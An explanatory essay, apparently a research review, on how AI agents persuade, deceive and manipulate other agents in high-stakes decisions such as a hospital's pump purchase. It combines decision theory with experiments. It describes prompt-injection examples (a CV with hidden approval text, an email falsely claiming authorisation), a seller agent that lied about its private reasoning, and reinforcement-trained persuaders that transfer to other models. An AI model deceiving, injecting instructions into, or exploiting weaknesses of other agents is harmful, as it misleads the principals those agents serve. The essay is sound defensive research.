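# Persuasion and manipulation between AI agents in high-stakes decisions: the case for defences on the receiving side

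## What do persuasion and manipulation mean when both sides are AI agents?

AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web or placing an order, on behalf of a person or an organisation. As organisations deploy more agents, these increasingly act on messages that other agents wrote. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase to mean one agent's deliberate steering of another agent's behaviour towards an outcome. Much of this influence is harmless or useful, as when agents correct one another's mistakes or negotiate deals that suit both sides. But a harmful message can look the same as a useful one to the agent that receives it.

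Suppose a hospital group's purchasing agent needs to buy 400 infusion pumps. Agents for three suppliers reply with prices, test results and reasons to choose their pumps. Each supplier's agent is a sender, an agent whose message may change another agent's decision. The purchasing agent is the receiver, which reads the messages and decides. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, so the hospital group is the receiver's principal and each supplier is the principal of its own sender. The interests of the hospital group and the suppliers partly overlap, because both sides gain from a sale that works. Their interests conflict over the price and over whether a sender discloses a battery fault from last year.

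Researchers already simulate purchases of roughly this kind. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language-model buyers and sellers negotiate a supply contract 9,840 times. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations, but when the same company's models played both sides, the buyer's average share of the gains ranged from 40% with OpenAI's models to 70% with Alibaba's. A principal's outcome can therefore depend a good deal on which model negotiates for it.

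### What a language-model agent reads

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn the model into an agent, a developer puts it in a loop. Software gives the model its instructions and a task, and the model writes a next step. The software then carries out that step, adds the result to the text and hands the whole text back to the model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe this text as a single continuous stream that holds the developer's instructions, the user's requests, retrieved pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Labels divide the stream into ranked roles. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat outside material as information, not as instructions.

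The labels are weaker than they look, because a language model has no built-in line between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a properly written database query, which treats a customer's entry as data whatever it contains. A language model only predicts the next token, so the hospital's budget rule, a laboratory's test report and a supplier's sales pitch all reach the purchasing agent in the same form, and the model has to work out which is which. Ye and colleagues found that models do this largely by style, and that they internally represent text that sounds like a trusted role in much the same way as text that really comes from that role.

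### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Smith and colleagues distinguish three forms of influence by how each changes a decision. In persuasion, the sender supplies information, arguments or framings that the receiver uses in its reasoning, and the receiver comes to prefer the requested action. For example, a supplier's agent persuades when it points out that its pump takes the batteries the hospital already stocks.

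Deception causes the receiver to hold a false belief, though its reasoning from that belief may be faultless. Deception also requires different skills, because the sender has to identify what the receiver cannot check and then keep a false story consistent.

Coercion works on the receiver's incentives. The sender threatens or imposes penalties, and the receiver gives way to avoid them. A supplier's agent might threaten to withhold spare parts for pumps that the hospital already owns. A threat can work even if the receiving agent feels nothing, because the agent still depends on access to its tools, on finishing its task and on its performance scores. A remark that stock is running low is information rather than coercion if it is true and the sender did not help cause the shortage.

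Studies of influence on humans usually ask how covert the influence is and how much autonomy the target keeps. Smith and colleagues avoid both measures, arguing that nobody yet understands what awareness or autonomy would mean in an AI agent. One advantage of their definitions is that an observer can check much of what they mention, such as whether a statement contradicts the documents. Real conversations still mix forms of influence. In their tests of agents seeking approval from an overseer, 57% of the transcripts meant to show pure persuasion contained a false claim, although the instructions forbade fabrication.

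Other writers use "persuasion" much more broadly. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research group Forethought, includes deception, relationship-building and hijacking attention. An estimate of how persuasive AI systems are in that sense is weak evidence of how well they argue honestly.

### Manipulation

Persuasion as defined above includes bad arguments as well as good ones, and also framing. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate, though the two figures carry the same information. Suspect influence is usually called manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what that word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most of their accounts into three families.

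On one account, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clear case, if it worked as popularly imagined. But guilt trips and exaggerated sales talk pass through the target's deliberation, so a strict reading excludes most of what people call manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a milder version, which equates manipulation with hidden influence. Nagging is a problem for that version because everyone notices it. The account is also hard to apply to AI receivers. Every message enters the text that the model processes, so in one sense nothing bypasses the model, and "hidden from the model" has no settled meaning.

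A rival account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, misplaced attention or an unfitting emotion. In Claudia Mills's version, the manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account and grants that it covers many standard cases, but argues that it fails. One common objection is that peer pressure and nagging can manipulate people without tricking them.

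Those examples suit the view of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced of a drug's merits but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. A supplier's agent that repeats one request forty times would also fit, if the receiver gave in only because of the repetition. Most defenders of this view claim only that some manipulation works by pressure, which doesn't explain what those cases have in common with other manipulation. Shlomo Cohen concludes that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture the concept.

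For an agent deciding what to do with a message, the most useful definition of manipulation seems to be one close to Joel Rudinow's. In 1978 he defined it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Slightly more broadly, it is influence that works through a weakness in how the receiver decides, rather than through good reasons. Deception is one form of manipulation because it exploits the receiver's inability to check. A slanted framing can then be both persuasion and manipulation, since the first term describes the process and the second describes what made it effective.

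This definition needs a standard for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to similar accounts, since reasons may be moral, prudential or subjective, among other kinds. The problem is milder for an agent with a principal. For the purchasing agent, a good reason is a consideration that bears on which pump serves the hospital.

The definition also leaves out the sender's intent, which is a more contentious choice. Some philosophers hold that manipulation requires intent. On that view, an algorithm that merely learned which messages work could not manipulate anyone. Michael Klenk takes a middle position, that a manipulator is careless about whether its method reveals genuine reasons. The dispute matters for assigning blame, but it matters less to a receiver, because the receiver cannot inspect the sender's intentions.

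### Three hard cases

Suppose a supplier's agent truthfully lists six hospitals where its pumps ran for a year without a fault, but leaves out two that sent theirs back. Smith and colleagues would score the list as containing no false claims, because they check for statements that the documents contradict. Yet if the purchasing agent concludes that no hospital had trouble, the list has caused a false belief, just as deception would. If the purchasing agent instead assumes that sellers name their happiest customers, it will treat the list as weak evidence and come to no harm. Whether the list deceives therefore depends on the receiver as much as on the sender. Leaving out information cannot by itself make a message wrong, since every message leaves something out, and even an accurate nutrition label nudges shoppers towards health and away from taste.

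A supplier's agent might read an outdated stock record and sincerely promise delivery in ten days when it will take sixty. This is not manipulation on Mills's account, because the sender does not know its reason is bad, and Smith and colleagues' definitions concern deliberate influence. The hospital still waits fifty extra days. Outsiders may also struggle to tell such an error from a lie. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports a bargaining test in which a seller agent privately reasoned that the buyer's offer would be profitable but claimed the opposite in its message, and the buyer agent adopted the false claim in its later reasoning. Even with access to both agents' reasoning, the paper does not infer that the seller intended to deceive or that the claim caused the buyer's choice.

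The best reason to focus on the receiver is that a sender can be honestly mistaken. Sender-side measures, such as honesty training or laws against false claims, make senders honest or limit what they may say, but they do nothing about honest errors. A receiver-side defence is a measure in the receiver or its surroundings that works whatever the sender's motives are. For example, checking the delivery date against the warehouse's records would catch a false date whether the sender was lying or mistaken.

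In the last case, the pump really is the best buy, and an independent laboratory has confirmed it. The supplier's agent restates the laboratory's result eleven times in different words and adds that leading hospitals agree. If the purchasing agent buys because of the test result, the extra arguments had no effect. If it buys because twelve arguments look stronger than one, the supplier has manipulated it into the right decision. This counts as manipulation on Massimo Renzo's account, which includes leading people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The hospital loses nothing this time, but another supplier can exploit the same weakness to sell it a worse pump.

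### Where persuasion ends and prompt injection begins

Prompt injection is text that the receiver wrongly treats as an instruction. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) traces it to the model's inability to reliably distinguish authoritative instructions from untrusted content. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model itself. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in a web page, email or document that the model later reads. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells the recruiter's system to approve it for interview but gives no reason to hire the applicant.

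*On Task, Off Track* (2026) states the boundary well: untrusted content may supply information and even guidance on the task, but its instructions cannot authorise an agent to depart from the task. In the pump example, the test is whether a message changed the purchasing agent's beliefs about the options or its understanding of its job.

That test does not always give a clear answer. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering, the security term for attacks that work by misleading people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Its example is an email that reads like ordinary office correspondence and says the recipient's assistant already has full authorisation for the steps the email requests. The attack worked half the time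 in testing. The claim of authorisation is false and is meant to make an instruction look legitimate, so the email is both deception and injection. Filtering out such messages poses the same problem as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it would need.

Content can also skew an agent's reasoning without giving it an order. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* describes a taxonomy that separates hidden commands from emotive or authoritative-sounding content that has this effect. Even a perfect barrier against outside instructions would therefore leave the hospital exposed to a false specification sheet, because its purchasing agent has to read such sheets to do its job.

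### When a changed decision is a worse one

We judge whether a message did harm by comparing the receiver's decision with its unadvised decision, the choice it makes when it has not seen the message. Decision quality is how well the chosen action serves the receiver's principal compared with the unadvised decision. If *U*(*a*) is the value of action *a* to the principal, *a*₀ is the unadvised decision and *a*₁ is the decision after the message, then the message's effect is *U*(*a*₁) − *U*(*a*₀), which is negative if the message made the decision worse. Because sound advice sometimes turns out badly, the fair measure is the average effect over many similar decisions.

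A changed answer is therefore not harmful in itself. Suppose the purchasing agent is about to buy pump B and believes there is a 10% chance that it has a serious fault. This is the agent's prior, the probability it gives to a claim before receiving a message. A competitor's agent then sends a genuine recall notice for pump B, and the purchasing agent raises the probability to 70%, which is its posterior. It switches to another pump, and the hospital is better off even though the sender was self-interested.

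In *Under the Influence* (2026), a second language model sends suggestions to an agent that is shopping online, navigating websites or choosing code to merge. The second model's hidden aim is either to help the agent or to mislead it, and it can identify the best choice in both conditions. Designs like this allow researchers to measure separately two rates that a simple count of changed answers would combine. Susceptibility is how often a receiver abandons a correct decision after a misleading message, and receptiveness is how often it abandons a wrong decision after a correct message. An agent that ignored all advice would score zero on both, and its principal would lose every correction. The principal needs the agent to have vigilance, the ability to tell which messages to use and which to discard.

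Comparing an agent's decision with the one it would have made unadvised is difficult in practice. In the approval tests of Smith and colleagues, the overseer reads a proposal from the other agent even in the baseline runs, where nobody has told that agent to exert influence. The tests therefore measure the effect of the added influence, not of the whole message. Runs with influence also give the overseer more chances to approve, because they continue after a rejection, while baseline runs stop at the first decision.

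A decision is high-stakes when a wrong choice would cause a large loss, the choice is hard to reverse, and there is little time to check. These conditions make one another worse. If the hospital can return the pumps within a month, it may discover a false claim about reliability in time to send them back, but if the contract is final, the same claim can cost it the full price and put patients at risk. The stakes are lower in OpenAI's example of a customer-service agent. Customers may well lie to it about a missing refund, but fixed limits on what it can pay out contain the loss.

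Unlike the other conditions, a shortage of time is something the sender can often create. A supplier's agent cannot easily make the hospital's order larger, but it can announce that its offer expires in an hour.

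## When does an interested party's message make a decision worse?

A theorem in decision theory implies that an ideal purchasing agent would lose nothing, on average, by reading every sales pitch it receives, even though suppliers' agents write those pitches to win a sale.

The theorem concerns free information, which takes no money or effort to obtain or use. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage and I. J. Good with showing that such information never has negative expected utility for a decision maker who updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times likelier the message is if the claim is true than if it is false. Graves extends the result to evidence that is itself uncertain. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a neglected forerunner of Good's 1967 argument in a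 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

To prove this, suppose the purchasing agent would buy pump A without advice, and call that decision *a*₀. After any message *m*, the agent picks the action *a*ₘ with the highest expected value given that message. Pump A is still on sale, so E[*U*(*a*ₘ) | *m*] ≥ E[*U*(*a*₀) | *m*]. Averaging over all possible messages turns the right-hand side into E[*U*(*a*₀)], the expected value of deciding without advice. The agent therefore does at least as well on average by reading the message, and strictly better if some message would lead it to an option that it then prefers to pump A.

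The proof does not depend on the sender's goodwill. If a supplier is equally likely to praise its pump whether or not the pump is any good, the praise does not change the odds, and the agent sticks with pump A. But this holds only if the agent knows that the supplier behaves this way. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) notes that the standard model assumes a receiver has an accurate prior, knows how the sender chooses its messages, updates by Bayes' rule, and knows its own utility function exactly. These conditions are hard for any receiver to meet, including a language model.

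### The prosecutor and the judge

A receiver can meet all of these demands and still do largely what the sender wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. Before learning anything about the defendant, the prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The law then requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome honestly.

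With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right about 70 defendants in every 100. A perfectly thorough investigation would lead to 30 convictions, all correct. The prosecutor can get more convictions by ordering an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 defendants is then guilty with probability 30/60, which just meets the judge's standard, so the judge convicts them all. The judge acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

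The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, yet convicts twice as many people as are guilty. The judge is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, or 70 in 100, the same as by acquitting everyone. The theorem holds, but only just, because the 30 wrongful convictions exactly cancel the benefit of the 30 correct ones. Only the prosecutor gains from the information. The prosecutor has done no harm compared with the judge's unadvised decisions, but a thorough investigation would have led to 30 more correct decisions in every 100.

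The example also shows a limit on how often a sender can succeed. Under Bayes' rule, the judge's posteriors must average out to the prior, as they do here (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The posterior therefore cannot reach 50% in more than 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication with the same kind of receiver, so the 60% limit also applies to lies and vague hints. If a sender gets the decision it wants in 80% of a large set of cases like these, the receiver must be making a mistake, even if nobody can say which messages were misleading.

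A prosecutor who did not know the judge's exact standard would leave some margin. If the prosecutor accuses 40% of the innocent instead of 3/7, the judge convicts 58 defendants in 100 and decides 72 of the 100 cases correctly. Such small doubts usually make little difference to the sender. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) shows that the model's main prediction generically survives slight uncertainty about what the receiver wants. The paper also constructs an exception, in which a job candidate's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to below 0.1 because the recruiter values a long-term contract very slightly less than the candidate assumed.

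The requirement to report honestly matters much more. Kamenica (2019) notes that this model, which economists call Bayesian persuasion, gives the sender more power to commit itself than other models of communication do. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption for cases where law or practice enforces it. For example, the US Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and researchers must register clinical trials before enrolling anyone if they want a major medical journal to consider the results. A supplier that lends the hospital ten pumps for a month comes close to meeting the requirement, but one whose agent sends an email does not. Language models can still play the sender's part well, and in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained even small models to play it better.

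### How much trust an accusation deserves

If the prosecutor may say anything and the judge believes every accusation, the prosecutor's best policy is to accuse everyone. The judge then convicts everyone and is right 30% of the time, 40 percentage points worse than without any message.

Receivers more often face a mixture of senders. Suppose that honest prosecutors accuse only the guilty, biased ones accuse everybody, and the judge cannot tell which kind brought the case. If *h* is the share of honest prosecutors, a judge who follows every accusation correctly convicts all the guilty and acquits the innocent defendants who had an honest prosecutor, so a share 0.3 + 0.7*h* of the verdicts are right. Acquitting everyone is right 70% of the time, so following accusations is more accurate only if *h* is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. At exactly 4/7, the prosecutors together accuse 3/7 of the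 innocent, just as the single clever prosecutor did.

What the judge believes about *h* determines whether the judge follows accusations. What *h* really is determines how well that works out.

| Honest share the judge believes in | True honest share | What the judge does | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Follows accusations | 93% |
| 90% | 30% | Follows accusations | 51% |
| 30% | 90% | Acquits everyone | 70% |
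| 30% | 30% | Acquits everyone | 70% |

In this example, misplaced trust takes the judge from 70% to 51%, a loss of 19 points, while misplaced distrust keeps the judge at 70% when it could have reached 93%, a missed gain of 23 points. A study that counted only the decisions that messages made worse would not detect the missed gain, because distrust never leaves the judge worse off than receiving no message.

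A sender's power to persuade can also collapse suddenly as trust declines. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) analyses a sender that commissions a study and may be able to influence the report. In the judge's case, suppose the prosecutor can rewrite the findings with probability *q*. While *q* is below 3/7, the prosecutor can make up for the judge's suspicion by commissioning a more accurate investigation, and the conviction rate stays at 60%. Once *q* passes 3/7, even a perfect investigation can't make an accusation credible, and convictions fall to zero. The paper proves that such drops can occur and that the receiver can even benefit when the sender has more influence over the report. One reason is that a sender under suspicion may have to commission a more informative study to persuade anyone.

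All of this assumes that the receiver can assign a single value to *h*. An agent dealing with an unfamiliar supplier may only be able to say that the honest share lies between 20% and 90%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to decision makers with imprecise probabilities, given the existing plausible theories of how they should choose. Some of these decision makers could reasonably prefer not to look at free evidence. The result depends on contested assumptions about how they handle a sequence of choices, so it is a weaker reason for worry than the risk of misjudging the sender.

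### When interests partly match

The biased prosecutors wanted a conviction whatever the truth was. Other senders want the receiver's decision to depend on the facts, but not in quite the way that is best for the receiver. Suppose a supplier's agent knows what share of the hospital's pumps will need repairs. The hospital wants a service contract that covers exactly that share, and the supplier wants it to cover 12 percentage points more. The hospital cannot verify what the supplier's agent tells it, and the supplier faces no penalty for lying.

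Economists call such messages cheap talk, and Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a receiver can learn from them. If the hospital took every figure at face value, the supplier would add 12 points to the true one. If the hospital expected this and subtracted 12, the supplier would do better by adding more. An exact figure therefore can't remain credible, though a vague one can. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with theories of verifiable disclosure, in which senders can withhold facts but not lie.

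If the true share is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the supplier's bias is 0.12, then in the most informative arrangement possible the supplier says only whether the share is below or above 0.26. The hospital responds with the midpoint of the range, covering 13% of the pumps after "low" and 63% after "high". A supplier whose true figure is exactly 0.26 would like 38% coverage, which is halfway between the two responses, so it does not mind which message it sends. With any lower figure it prefers to say "low", and with any higher one "high", so it has no reason to lie and the hospital can believe its message.

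For any bias, each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times that bias, so a larger bias leaves room for fewer ranges. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculate that biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 allow at most 7, 4, 3 and 2 distinct messages. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the hospital can learn nothing. Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria take this form under much more general conditions. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in part of the proof, but repaired it and confirmed the theorem.

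Even two vague messages help the hospital. If its loss is the square of the gap between the coverage it buys and the coverage it needs, its average loss is 0.083 when it ignores the supplier and 0.035 when it listens for "low" or "high". It would do better still if it gullibly bought whatever coverage the supplier named, because it would overshoot by 12 points and lose only about 0.014. Trusting the supplier does little harm because the coverage the supplier wants rises and falls with the coverage the hospital needs. A biased prosecutor's accusations carry no information at all, so a judge who trusts them does very badly. How much harm trust can do therefore depends on how closely the sender's preferred action follows the truth, as well as on whether the sender has an interest of its own.

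At the other extreme, *Signaling Games* (2007) points out that cheap talk conveys nothing when the sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way whatever the facts are. If a supplier's agent always wants the hospital to buy its pump, its unsupported claim that the pump is excellent deserves no weight. Communication can also fail when both parties want exactly the same thing, because there is always an equilibrium in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the facts and the receiver ignores them. These results describe what fully strategic parties would do, but current language models do not always behave that way as senders. In this game, the models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested revealed much more than the theory predicts.

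### Misjudged motives

Misjudging the sender does damage only when the error is large enough to change the decision. A judge who thinks that 90% of prosecutors are honest when the true share is 60% will follow accusations, which is still the right decision at 60%. To test a receiver for this failure, an experimenter can fix the share of honest senders, let the receiver learn about them as it would in real use, and then lower the share step by step. The receiver fails if it keeps following messages after the share drops below the point where following them improves its decisions.

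Excessive trust and excessive suspicion have different effects when the sender can adapt. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) considers parties such as a consultant and a client, who care about different but connected parts of a problem. A client that overestimates how often their interests coincide is easier to persuade and can end up worse off, because the consultant can send the wrong message more often. A client that underestimates this gains at the consultant's expense. Suspicion gained the judge nothing in the table above because the prosecutors there do not change what they say.

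Suppose instead that the original prosecutor knows the judge will not convict below a 90% probability of guilt. The prosecutor's best investigation now accuses all the guilty and only about one in 21 innocent people, and the judge is right almost 97% of the time. A demanding standard works here because the sender knows about it and can produce better evidence. If either condition fails, the judge only rejects some accusations that deserved belief.

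A receiver that misapplies Bayes' rule is safer underreacting to messages than overreacting. Suppose it always moves only part of the way from its prior to the correct posterior. If the partial move makes a new option look better than the old one, the full move would favour the new option at least as much, because expected value is linear in the probabilities. Such a receiver misses some good advice, but on average the messages it acts on do not make its decisions worse. Consistent with this, *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that persuasion does not hurt a receiver with the particular bias it studies. That receiver may do better or worse against a sender that knows the size of its bias than against one that mistakes it for a perfect Bayesian. Overreaction, by contrast, can make decisions worse. If an accusation warrants 40% confidence in guilt and a judge goes to 60%,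 the judge may convict someone who is more likely innocent than guilty.

### Unnoticed selection of evidence

Like the supplier's list of satisfied hospitals, genuine test results can mislead a receiver that overlooks how the sender chose them. Suppose 30% of pumps meet the hospital's needs. Suitable pumps always pass a certain bench test, and unsuitable ones pass 20% of the time by luck. If the supplier runs the test once and reports the result, the purchasing agent should buy only if the pump passes, and this policy gives the right decision 86% of the time.

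If the supplier can repeat the test privately and report only a pass, its message can make the agent's decision worse even though every result it reports is genuine. With two attempts, an unsuitable pump passes at least once 36% of the time, and an agent that assumes there was only one attempt is still right 75% of the time. With three attempts, the agent is right 66% of the time, which is worse than the 70% it would achieve by never buying. With five, it is right 53% of the time.

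In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the receiver can't see how many experiments the sender ran or which results it withheld, but it knows the sender could choose both, so it discounts the results it sees. Failing to discount them can make the decision worse. A test could give a receiver the same favourable result while varying how many results the sender had to choose from. The receiver's confidence should fall as that number rises. If it doesn't, the receiver is vulnerable to selective reporting. In the bench-test example, a pass should no longer be enough for the purchasing agent to buy once the number of attempts reaches three.

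### Arguments that cost too much to check

The theorem assumes that information is free, but an agent spends time and computing power on reading and checking it. Suppose a supplier claims its pumps will cut nursing time. A hospital that acts on the claim gains $40,000 if it is true and loses $160,000 if it is false, and half of such claims are true. Accepting the claim unchecked loses $60,000 on average. A $10,000 check lets the hospital act only when the claim is true, for an average net gain of $10,000. If the supplier buries the claim in a 300-page report that costs $30,000 to check, checking loses $10,000 on average, so the hospital should ignore the claim.

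So a sender can make a claim impractical to check by writing at greater length, or by setting a deadline that leaves no time for checking. This does not by itself make the decision worse, since the hospital can still ignore the claim. The decision gets worse if the agent relies on the report's apparent quality instead of the check it could not carry out. An ideal Bayesian never faces this problem, because it immediately sees everything an argument implies. A real receiver may follow a long argument step by step, miss a flaw in one step, and update as though it had verified them all.

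An experimenter could write several versions of a false argument that differ only in how hard the flaw is to find. A sound receiver will rely less on the argument as it gets harder to check. A vulnerable receiver will stay just as confident, but its decisions will become less accurate than if it had never seen the argument.

### Messages that change how the receiver reasons

In the proof, a message gives the receiver evidence but does not change its goals or how it reasons, so the receiver can always fall back on *a*₀. A language model reads messages and instructions as one text, so a message can also change its goals or reasoning. A supplier's agent might write that, "as agreed", delivery speed is the deciding criterion. If the purchasing agent adopts that criterion, it may reason correctly from it and still choose a pump that does not serve the hospital. Pump A is still available, but the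 agent now judges it by the wrong criterion.

This failure is easier to isolate than the others. Two messages that carry the same evidence should lead to the same decision, even if they differ in tone, repetition, order or resemblance to an instruction. If the decision changes with any of these, something other than the evidence has influenced the receiver. An experimenter can also ask the agent about an unrelated purchase before and after it reads the message. A pitch for infusion pumps contains no information about which beds to buy, so a change in the choice of beds would show that the message had altered the agent's goals or its standards of evidence. Each comparison needs many repetitions, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

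Threats fall outside the theorem for a related reason. The proof depends on the assumption that receiving a message does not change what the options are worth, but a supplier threatens to withhold spare parts only because it expects the purchasing agent to read the threat and give in. The supplier would have less reason to threaten an agent known never to read threats. Ignorance can therefore protect an agent against coercion, even though it never helps an ideal receiver of evidence.

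### Many receivers, one error

Even where the guarantee holds for each receiver, it covers only that receiver's average result. Suppose that 100 hospitals use the same model to buy pumps, and each has a 7% chance of choosing the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, about seven hospitals will choose wrongly. If any report that misleads one copy of the model misleads them all, there is a 7% chance that all 100 will. The expected number of mistakes is seven in both cases, but a regional shortage of working pumps could do far more than 100 times the harm of one hospital's mistake.

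Shared errors can also mislead an agent that treats agreement as evidence. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 30%, and each of five advisers judges such claims correctly 70% of the time. One adviser's endorsement raises the probability to 50%, and five independent endorsements would raise it to about 97%. But if all five advisers are repeating what one of them read, the probability is still 50%, and a receiver that treats their endorsements as independent will be far too confident.

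Researchers need to measure whether receiving agents err together more often than they would if their errors were independent. If two agents each err in 10% of cases, independent errors would coincide in 1% of cases. If both err together in nearly 10%, the second agent adds almost nothing as a check on the first. The measurement needs to use the same messages that the agents will face in deployment, since two models may fail independently on ordinary questions and still fall for the same misleading argument.

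## How easily are language models talked out of good decisions, and why?

Current language models can lose a great deal by reading a sender's messages, although an ideal receiver that knows its sender would lose nothing on average. The most direct evidence comes from *Under the Influence*, an experiment that tested how six models released in 2026 responded to a helpful or misleading adviser.

The agents faced three kinds of task. In web navigation, an agent followed links between copies of real websites to find a safe download of a video game, and it failed if it reached a page with a virus. In online shopping, it looked for the best of four real listings for the same item while avoiding a scam. In code merging, it chose among four proposed changes to a program, and only one closed a security hole. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-5, which saw everything the agent saw and wrote a new message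 for each decision. The agent knew only that the messages were suggestions from an external adviser.

Without advice, the six models succeeded in 67% to 74% of the tasks. Misleading advice cut their success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9 points. In the shopping tasks, misled agents found the best deal 22% of the time, slightly less often than if they had picked a listing at random.

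The misleading advisers did not need elaborate lies. One shopping task offered four cars from 1969, including a convertible at about half the price of the most expensive ones. The helpful adviser warned that this price was suspiciously far below the market, while the misleading adviser presented it as a saving of more than $40,000.

| Receiver | Success without advice | With misleading advice | With helpful advice | Share of honest advisers needed |
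|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 28% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% | 70% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% | 93% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% | 67% |

The last column shows what share of advisers would have to be honest for a model to do better with advice than without it, calculated as in the case of the judge and the mixed prosecutors. For the average model, that share is about two thirds. Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest share, 93%, because it lost as much as the others to bad advice and gained almost nothing from good advice. That figure is fragile, though. In shopping, helpful advice lowered the model's success from 70% to 60%, a difference of one task in ten.

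The models mostly did what the adviser suggested, whether the advice was good or bad. Bad advice lowered the average model's score by 40.6 points, while good advice raised it by 19.9. Good advice had fewer decisions to change, since only 28.8% would otherwise have been wrong, so the larger loss does not show that the models followed bad advice more readily. To produce these changes, the average model must have abandoned at least 69% of its wrong decisions when given good advice (its receptiveness) and at least 57% of its 71.2% correct decisions when given bad advice (its susceptibility).

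The experiment has only 24 tasks. The four web tasks count for a third of every average, and a single one can move a model's web score by 25 points. Without them, the average loss would be 36 points. Misleading advice lowered success in all 18 combinations of model and task type, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. GPT-5 wrote all the messages, so it is unclear how much of the damage depended on its particular skill. The code-merging agents also couldn't run the code, although real programming agents usually can. Grok 4.5 refused to look for pirated games until the researchers told it that the task was a game, and that framing may have made a bad choice seem less serious.

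A further test used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Misleading advice lowered performance by 20 points on average, but two of the six models, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8, did not get worse. So a model's loss in one kind of task does not reliably predict its loss in another. Skill at the task is not a reliable predictor either. Across the 18 combinations, the correlation between success without advice and success under misleading advice was 0.28, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few data points.

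Older models behaved in broadly the same way. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) gave GPT-4o difficult multiple-choice exam questions and then argued with its answers for three rounds. Arguments for wrong answers made it give up 51% of its correct answers, which reduced its accuracy from 56% to 27%. Arguments for the right answers made it give up 85% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy to 94%. The two experiments differ too much to show whether models have become harder to mislead since then, but neither gives any sign that the problem has gone away.

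### Senders that practise

GPT-5 had instructions to persuade but no special training for it. A supplier that sells through an agent every day has a reason to train a more persuasive one, and could do so with reinforcement learning, the method that Cheng and You used. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and the rewarded ones become more likely.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a sender on conversations with a single receiver, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The sender received rewards during the conversation for its effect on the receiver's belief, which the researchers estimated from the receiver's internal state. After training, the sender won acceptance from Qwen3-14B 52% of the time. With two receivers not used in its training, it won acceptance 75% of the time from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of the time from Claude Haiku 4.5.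 It did better with all three receivers than every untrained sender in the comparison.

This transfer matters for security because a sender could practise on a model that anyone can download and inspect internally, such as Qwen3-14B, then use what it learned on models that companies keep on their own servers, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the experiment, the sender persuaded at least one other receiver more often than the one it had practised on. However, a receiver that is persuaded may still be making the right decision.

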